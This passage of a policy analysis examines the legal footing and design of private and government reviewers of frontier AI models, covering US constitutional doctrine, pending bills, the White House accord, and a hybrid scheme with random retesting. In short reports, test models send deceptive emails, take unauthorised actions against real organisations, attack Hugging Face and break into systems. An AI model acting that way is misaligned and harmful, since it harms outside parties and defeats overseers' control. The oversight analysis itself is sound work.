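*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) deals with punishments that an appeal cannot undo. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that polices American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It tried to expel Alpine, a brokerage, through a fast-track process. Expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it and put Alpine out of business. The federal appeals court in Washington let the disciplinary hearing go ahead but blocked FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had had a chance to review the decision.

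FINRA's legal position is otherwise stronger than the horse-racing body's, because the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, remove its directors for cause or withdraw its regulatory role. Duncan relied on these differences, though the opinion left open whether FINRA's arrangement is constitutional.

Under the working test that follows from these cases, a public agency must be able to review, change or reject what the private body does. If the harm from a decision would be hard to reverse, the agency must be able to do so before the decision takes effect. No court has applied the test to a reviewer of AI models, so the table below is a prediction.

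| What the reviewer can do | An official must agree first | An official can reverse it later | No official can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report its findings | Safe | Safe | Probably safe, if the report has no automatic legal effect |
| Refuse an approval that the developer needs for release | Probably safe | Doubtful | Likely to fail |
| Order a shutdown | Probably safe | Likely to fail in the Fifth Circuit, doubtful elsewhere | Very likely to fail |

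#### A reviewer that only reports

The Illinois audit and the FRONTIER Act's assessments look safe because they produce reports and leave every decision to someone else. Their weakest point is the reviewer's legal right to see records, which resembles the subpoena and search powers that the Fifth Circuit counted among those belonging to the executive. But under the FRONTIER Act, a reviewer that was refused access could not sue on its own and would have to ask the federal attorney general, or a state attorney general who had joined the scheme, to do so. Letting the agency narrow or cancel a reviewer's demands would reduce the remaining risk.

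#### A reviewer whose approval is needed

Suppose the law bars Larkspur, the imaginary developer, from releasing a model without approval from its reviewer, Harrow, and Harrow refuses. If no official can overrule Harrow, a private organisation has banned the model.

A right of appeal to the agency would help. The agency could have 30 days to review the evidence afresh and approve the release itself if it disagreed with Harrow. Larkspur would still lose those 30 days because of a private decision, so the table lists this version as doubtful. But delaying a new product by a month is much less serious than closing a whole business, which was the threat in *Alpine*. Congress could also copy Medicare, which lets a hospital choose inspection by a state agency instead of a private accreditor.

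One precedent that favours this design is *Texas v. Rettig* (2021), in which the Fifth Circuit upheld a federal rule requiring a private actuary to certify certain Medicaid payment rates before the government would approve them. The federal health department had reviewed the actuaries' professional standards and kept the final decision on the contracts. But AI reviewers have no comparably settled standards for an agency to adopt, so their approvals would involve much more discretion.

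#### A reviewer that can order a shutdown

A reviewer's order to switch off a model that customers already use would cause immediate losses that a later reversal could not fully repair. Such an order would raise both the problem in *Alpine* and the one in the horse-racing case. It would be safer for the reviewer to recommend a shutdown and for an official to decide within hours.

#### Private bodies that count as government

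Congress cannot avoid these questions just by calling an organisation private. The Supreme Court has treated Amtrak, the passenger railway, as part of the government because Congress created it, gave it public goals and let the government control its board. METR would almost certainly count as private, but a new national body to supervise AI reviewers might not if officials chose its directors. If that body counted as part of the government and held significant federal power, its leaders would have to be appointed as the Constitution requires for federal officers. For the most senior posts, the president would nominate them and the Senate would confirm them.

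State courts apply their own versions of the doctrine, so its reach is different in the states. In 1997, for example, the Texas Supreme Court found that the state had given too much power to a private foundation that charged cotton growers for boll weevil control. Illinois's auditors and California's IVOs cannot give developers binding orders, so they should be fairly safe from such challenges.

### Compelled access and trade secrets

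The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. It normally restrains only the government, but a private reviewer may count as the government's agent if the law requires or strongly encourages it to search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests by private railways because federal regulations had strongly encouraged the tests.

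Mandatory review can still be lawful. Courts generally let agencies demand business records if the request is relevant and reasonably limited, but the company must have a chance to object before it is punished. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because a hotelkeeper who refused could be arrested on the spot. The FRONTIER Act has no special procedure for a developer that thinks an IVO has asked for too much, and a developer that refuses could face daily fines. Giving the developer a short period to take the dispute to a neutral official would make the bill less vulnerable to legal challenge.

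Surprise visits are harder to justify, because the Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated trades, such as selling guns or liquor, and AI development has no comparable history of regulation. Inspectors could instead get a warrant based on a neutral inspection schedule, without showing that the developer had probably broken the law.

Developers may also argue that compelled access takes their trade secrets. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned safety data a pesticide maker had given the government. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed data after explicitly promising to keep it confidential. But the company had no claim to compensation for data it had submitted without that promise, knowing that officials might disclose it. Congress can therefore make review a condition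 of selling a frontier model, provided it sets the confidentiality rules beforehand and officials follow them.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let developers impose narrowly tailored confidentiality rules on IVOs. It would also exempt assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests. The exemption would protect secrets, but journalists could not use such a request to check whether a developer had removed too much from the public version.

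### Compelled publication

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are most tolerant of rules that require a business to disclose plain facts about what it sells. They are more suspicious of rules that make a company give an opinion on a contested subject.

Two 2024 rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, show that the First Amendment can limit what governments require companies to report. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material. The court applied the First Amendment even though those assessments would have gone to officials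 rather than the public.

AI developers could cite both cases to challenge a duty to publish their views on catastrophic risk. The analogy is imperfect, because the California laws concerned what people say and read online, while a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen concerns a product's dangers. A duty to publish test results, or to disclose that an audit took place, is easier to defend than a duty to state that a model's risk is unacceptable.

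Illinois requires the developer to publish a summary of the audit, so a developer could object that it is being forced to spread criticism it rejects. New York's bill would largely avoid this objection by having the reviewer publish its own summary.

### Lawsuits against reviewers

Without a special immunity like the one in the FRONTIER Act, a reviewer's liability depends mostly on state law. Courts have often been reluctant to let people who weren't an accountant's clients sue over a careless audit, because one mistake could lead to unlimited claims. They have been more willing to allow suits over physical injuries. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. A reviewer that let an AI developer advertise its approval could face a similar claim.

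Reviewers with government-like powers may get more protection from lawsuits. Courts have given FINRA and the stock exchanges immunity from damages for their regulatory work, reasoning that they do work the government would otherwise do. A reviewer that only writes reports for a paying developer has a weaker claim to immunity, so although this design is the safest under the nondelegation doctrine, it may leave the reviewer most exposed to lawsuits.

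### Federal attempts to displace state laws

Congress can override state AI laws but has so far been unwilling to do so broadly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law, so the task force needs a federal statute or a constitutional argument. One such argument is that a state law unduly burdens interstate commerce. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

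The FRONTIER Act would give the federal government a much stronger basis for blocking state audit laws. Its clause on state laws covers audits of a developer's risk management, checks on its legal compliance, and any duty to give reviewers access to models or source code. The clause blocks only "new" obligations but does not define the word. Illinois could argue that its audit law is not new, although the audits have not begun. That argument is harder to make because the clause bans states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and a state can only enforce a law it already has.

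The clause also protects more companies than the bill regulates. It applies to anyone who builds or owns an AI model, but the federal audits cover only developers above the bill's thresholds. A company below those thresholds would face no federal audit, and states could not require their own. Limiting the clause to companies the bill regulates would fix this.

Under the bill, states could still apply general laws that do not single out AI developers, including ordinary negligence law. California's register of auditors might survive because it places duties on auditors, not developers. The bill also lets states set rules for their own purchases of AI, so California could refuse to buy models from any developer that had not hired an IVO. For a developer with large government contracts, that condition might be nearly as effective as a legal duty.

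### The European counterpart

The European Union's version of the doctrine began with *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The authority that ran the European coal and steel market had let two private-law bodies manage a scheme that taxed steelmakers' use of scrap metal to subsidise scrap imports. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment, and the European Court of Justice annulled it. The court held that the authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks under its own supervision, but not broad discretion over policy.

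The court has since applied the rule more flexibly to public agencies. In 2014 it let the EU's financial markets regulator ban short selling, a way of betting that a price will fall, because the law closely defined when the regulator could act. The court might not be as flexible with a private reviewer.

Article 92 of the AI Act easily satisfies *Meroni* because the outside experts only test a model, and the Commission decides whether to restrict or recall it. A law that let those experts decide how much catastrophic risk Europeans should accept would probably fail. Europe does allow some private approval. Notified bodies can refuse a certificate that a medical device maker needs, but national authorities appoint them and EU law gives them detailed written requirements to apply. Legislators would have to define in law what counts as safe enough before a similar scheme could work for frontier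 AI.

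## Delegated review compared with self-regulation and direct agency oversight

Courts give legislatures broad freedom to use private reviewers, but a legislature could instead leave safety to the companies or have government staff do all the oversight. The United States is currently trying weak versions of these two alternatives.

### Self-regulation and the White House accord

Under self-regulation, a developer writes its own safety framework, runs the tests and decides what the results mean. OpenAI's framework rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, among other things, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when told only the goal. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a later version, Astra 6.1, because it had failed the company's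 own safety tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

Self-regulation can therefore stop a release, probably faster than any outsider could. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and chose to announce the result. If another developer had seen similar results and released its model anyway, the public might never have known.

On September 29, the day after OpenAI's announcement about Astra 6.1, President Trump presented the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The one-page document asks each developer to take four steps:

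- set up internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- give an internal team the job of making sure that those controls work;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- appoint an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

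Trump signed the accord, as did Elon Musk for xAI, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they should apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) pointed out.

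The auditor's task is also narrow. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's text, under which the auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended". The accord does not call for a judgment on whether the intended controls are adequate. Larkspur, the imaginary developer with the biology test, could therefore pass such an audit, because its staff ran the test as the company intended.

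Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the accord and promised to name someone to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In November the administration had still not explained how it would monitor the companies (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*). The accord has still had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when signing agreements with four outside reviewers. Its text also says it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law later.

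### Government testers in Washington and London

CAISSI, the American testing centre formerly called CAISI, has done more than 40 evaluations, all with the developers' consent. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Congress has never formally authorised the centre. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, a draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June would have authorised it and allowed it $100 million a year.

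The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns lost the job within a week in April, after the White House realised Burns had worked for Anthropic, according to Washington Post reporting cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that in July the White House left the centre out of Gold Eagle, a new programme to coordinate reports of security flaws, although the centre's parent department took part.

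Other officials have taken over some of the work. In June Trump ordered agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models the framework covers. The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that officials wanted models as close to launch-ready as possible and appeared to have left out models whose weights anyone can download. A review that starts so late would miss problems that arise earlier in development, such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

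Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows what a better-funded state tester can do. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The institute gave OpenAI's models a computer connected to the network, but no passwords, and told them to take control of the research department's systems.

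| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI had expected its hardened cyber range to withstand every model released in 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on its first try. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the models did original security research to get in.

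The institute published the test's weaknesses along with the result. It had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and one important Windows security feature was not running. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. The result shows that the models could do most of a difficult attack alone, but not that they could defeat a well-staffed security team. The NCSC advised British organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. A nonprofit could have published the same finding, but could not have issued official national advice based on it.

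Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing in August but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

### Bank examiners and embedded reviewers

Anthropic compared METR's embedded staff to resident bank examiners, who are government employees working full-time inside the largest American banks. Many work for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury. The examiners read internal records, attend meetings and follow up on problems over months or years, roughly as an embedded reviewer does.

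The difference is that the OCC has legal powers it can use when a bank objects. Federal law lets its examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The OCC can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine the bank, or remove its executives. Banks can show examiners legally privileged documents without giving up the privilege against anyone else, whereas Anthropic's staff may not discuss such material with METR. Banks pay for this oversight through compulsory fees, but they do not hire the examiners and cannot turn them away.

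METR can publish its findings, which is one advantage it has over bank examiners. Examiners' reports and ratings are confidential, and a bank is not allowed to reveal its own rating. This secrecy helps prevent panics among depositors, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to notice when examiners are too lenient.

Resident examiners have sometimes failed. While OCC examiners worked inside Wells Fargo, its employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The OCC's own 2017 review found that by early 2010 its staff knew of about 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices, and that they had not followed them up properly. At Silicon Valley Bank, Federal Reserve supervisors found many of the problems but did not make the bank fix them in time, and 31 of their findings were still open when it collapsed in March 2023. An embedded AI reviewer with full legal powers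 could also fail to follow up warnings properly or to get known problems fixed in time.

### How the three approaches compare

The table gives a judgement of each approach as it works in December 2026, mainly in the United States and Britain.

| | Self-regulation | Delegated review | Direct agency oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise and pay | Strongest | Good, but very few people | Good in Britain, fragile in the US |
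| Speed | Fastest | Days to months, depending on access | About a month in the federal plan |
| Classified knowledge | Limited | Limited | Strongest |
| Independence from industry | None | Partial | Partial while testing is voluntary |
| Independence from politics | Fairly good | Fairly good, unless officials choose the reviewers | Poor in the US |
| Power to compel | None from outside | None yet | None for the two institutes; strong for the EU |
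| Public accountability | Weak | Better, but developers can remove evidence | Good in Britain, poor in the US |
| Cost to taxpayers | Almost none | Low | $10 million a year in the US, £66 million in Britain |

#### Expertise, speed and cost

Developers employ more experts than any reviewer and know their own models best. Governments often struggle to match their pay, though Britain's institute has built a large technical team. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* suggests that the Commerce Department set up a federally funded research centre, which could offer more competitive terms than an ordinary government office.

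There is one rough comparison between a state tester and a private one. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the commercial evaluator Irregular, reported that the model could exploit serious weaknesses in many systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. By December, the AI Security Institute, the state tester, had seen the same model take over a hardened network in every completed run. The tests were different, and the institute's setup error made its network easier to attack, so the results don't prove that Irregular's work was worse. They do suggest that one reassuring result from one tester is a poor basis for releasing a model.

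Running the institute's test was cheap, but building it took months. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the institute has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that low-budget tests can make a model look less capable than it is. Delegated review could move much of this cost to developers. Thorough reviews of five companies at $5 million each would cost $25 million a year, two and a half times CAISSI's budget but less than a third of the British institute's.

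An outside reviewer's speed depends mostly on when the developer provides the model. SecureBio had four business days with Astra before its release, while the federal framework allows up to 30 days. A developer can test throughout training, so neither a nonprofit nor a government agency will match its speed without continuous access.

Testing dangerous models also carries risks, and each approach has had accidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests. One of Meta's models broke into another company's systems after Irregular misconfigured a test and gave the model internet access. Nolan reported that two models in the AI Security Institute's July tests took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately connected those models to the internet. It did not allow internet access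 in the Zero Energy test, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

#### Secrets

Government has a clear advantage where a test depends on classified knowledge. A reviewer checking whether a model could help someone build a radiological weapon may need to know which details are still secret, and an intelligence agency knows more than a nonprofit about how foreign hackers work. Classified knowledge is much less useful for finding out whether a developer follows its own rules or whether its models deceive users.

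Private organisations can obtain security clearances, as defence contractors do, but they need a government sponsor and the process can take months. A law that created IVOs could start that process early. Giving every reviewer access to weapons secrets would still be unwise, because outsiders have already tried to break into METR's systems.

Secrecy also makes it harder to hold the government to account. Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders could not check a hidden framework's criteria or identify the evaluators. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made a similar complaint about rules that only the companies had seen. Some tests must stay secret, because publishing them would help attackers or let developers train models to pass them. But those risks don't justify hiding which models the government reviews, how long a review lasts or who can appeal.

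#### Independence from industry and from politics

A government tester does not need fees from developers, but under a voluntary system it still needs their cooperation. The AI Security Institute and CAISSI therefore face a milder form of the pressure on METR. They would keep their budgets after a dispute with OpenAI but might lose early access to its models. Developers can also influence the rules. Only a handful of companies took part when the White House discussed its framework, according to Nolan, and smaller companies feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the leading developers.

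The evidence of political pressure is stronger. The White House removed Burns, the centre's staff now report to it informally, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. Nobody has shown that officials changed a finding, and some people think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. But a developer the White House favours has less to fear from such a tester than a developer it doesn't, and the public can't check either company's results.

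Political pressure can also affect private reviewers. Trump administration officials distrusted leading evaluators partly because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good and has long worried that AI could cause human extinction. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called outside assessments "pseudoscience". An official who held that view and controlled licences could exclude evaluators like METR without interfering with their reports.

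The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have made government agencies less independent, and that this strengthens the case for private auditors. One of the rulings, *Trump v. Slaughter*, arose from the president's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The argument is only partly persuasive, because the federation's own plan has a federal clearinghouse accredit auditors and assign their work. A president could still influence AI reviews through the clearinghouse, though this would be harder than pressuring a government tester directly.

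### Should government review be compulsory?

In November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a powerful model, and information about its training and safety tests, before first releasing it or deploying it after a substantial change. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

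Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations are useful to developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government. He is right about today's evaluators, which have very few staff. Mandatory review is also more effective when the reviewer can enforce its conclusions.

The small number of developers also makes a state team practical. If about five companies train the most capable American models, six resident examiners at each would make a team of 30. If each examiner cost $500,000 a year, including salary, computing and support, the team would cost $15 million a year. That is more than CAISSI's budget, but only 15% of what the June draft would have allowed the agency.

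The first argument against direct agency oversight is that a politicised agency could misuse its power to block a release. In June 2026 the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models, citing national security, while the company was in a dispute with the administration. The block lasted nearly three weeks, until the Commerce Secretary announced that Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns. Those concerns may have been genuine, but without a published standard or an independent assessment, outsiders had no good way to tell whether the block was a safety decision or a punishment.

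Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has called even the voluntary federal framework a "de facto licensing regime". That complaint would apply more strongly to compulsory review. A developer that made a substantial change every two months would have a model under NSA review for half the year, even without extensions. Some delay may be justified for the sake of safety, but an understaffed reviewer would cause delay without much benefit.

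Allowing release after a missed review deadline protects developers from officials who block a model by doing nothing, but an overworked NSA could then let a dangerous model through by default. Congress could reduce this risk by funding the reviews properly, or by letting an official extend the deadline if the official publishes a specific reason.

The scope of the review is a bigger weakness. As MeriTalk describes the bill, the NSA would check whether models could help with attacks and weapons, but not whether they tend to deceive people or escape control. A review before release might also have missed the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it may value some of the abilities it would have to judge. Trahan has argued that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

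### Combining private reviewers with a public inspector

Government and private reviewers are good at different parts of the work, so a law could use both. In 2025, CAISI's predecessor tried an early version of this idea when it chose the company Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. According to Scale AI, the government would help create the tests and independent organisations would run them. Later that year Meta, itself an AI developer, bought 49% of Scale AI. An agency that relies on private reviewers has to keep checking their independence after appointing them.

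Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-led body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Such a body would have plenty of expertise, but the companies with the most to lose from strict standards would help run it. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse is a better starting point because developers would not choose their own auditors.

A stronger hybrid could work as follows:

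1. A civilian agency publishes the standard that developers must meet, including a limit on acceptable risk and minimum terms of access for reviewers.
2. The agency licenses reviewers. Koivula and Tlaie suggest requiring a record of successful testing, strong internal security and approved methods that can change with the technology.
3. A lottery assigns a licensed reviewer to each developer for several years, after excluding reviewers with conflicts of interest.
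4. The reviewer examines the company's framework, records and models, while government specialists run the tests that need classified knowledge.
5. The agency repeats some of the reviewer's tests without warning.
6. Officials, not the reviewer, decide whether to fine the developer or restrict a model.

The agency might need to repeat only a small share of the tests to detect falsification. Suppose Harrow, the imaginary reviewer, reports 200 test results on Larkspur's model and has falsified ten of them. If the agency repeats a random 20, it has a 66% chance of including at least one false result. If it repeats 40, the chance is 90%. These figures assume a repeat test always exposes a false result, which is optimistic if the model's answers vary from one run to the next.

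Random checks are much less effective when the decision to release a model depends on one result. If Harrow has hidden a single dangerous finding among the 200 tests, repeating 20 of them has only a 10% chance of including it, and repeating 40 has a 20% chance. In the earlier invented example, where Larkspur chose and paid Harrow, the chance of exposure had to be above 30% before Harrow did better by reporting honestly. The agency should therefore always repeat the few tests that the release decision depends on, and choose at random from the rest.

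The agency could not recheck Harrow's judgement in the same way. For an adequacy assessment, it could instead ask a second reviewer to read the same evidence before seeing the first reviewer's conclusion. If the two disagreed, officials would know where to look more closely, though the disagreement would not prove that either reviewer was dishonest.

A hybrid would still need government staff capable of running the tests, since they would have to repeat some of them. The AI Security Institute could probably do this work now. CAISI would need more money, a permanent director and some protection from the White House. Congress could set a minimum number of repeat tests in law and require the agency to publish how often the results contradicted the reviewer's findings. If the agency then stopped checking, as Medicare's administrators did with hospital accreditors during the pandemic, legislators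 and the public would at least find out.
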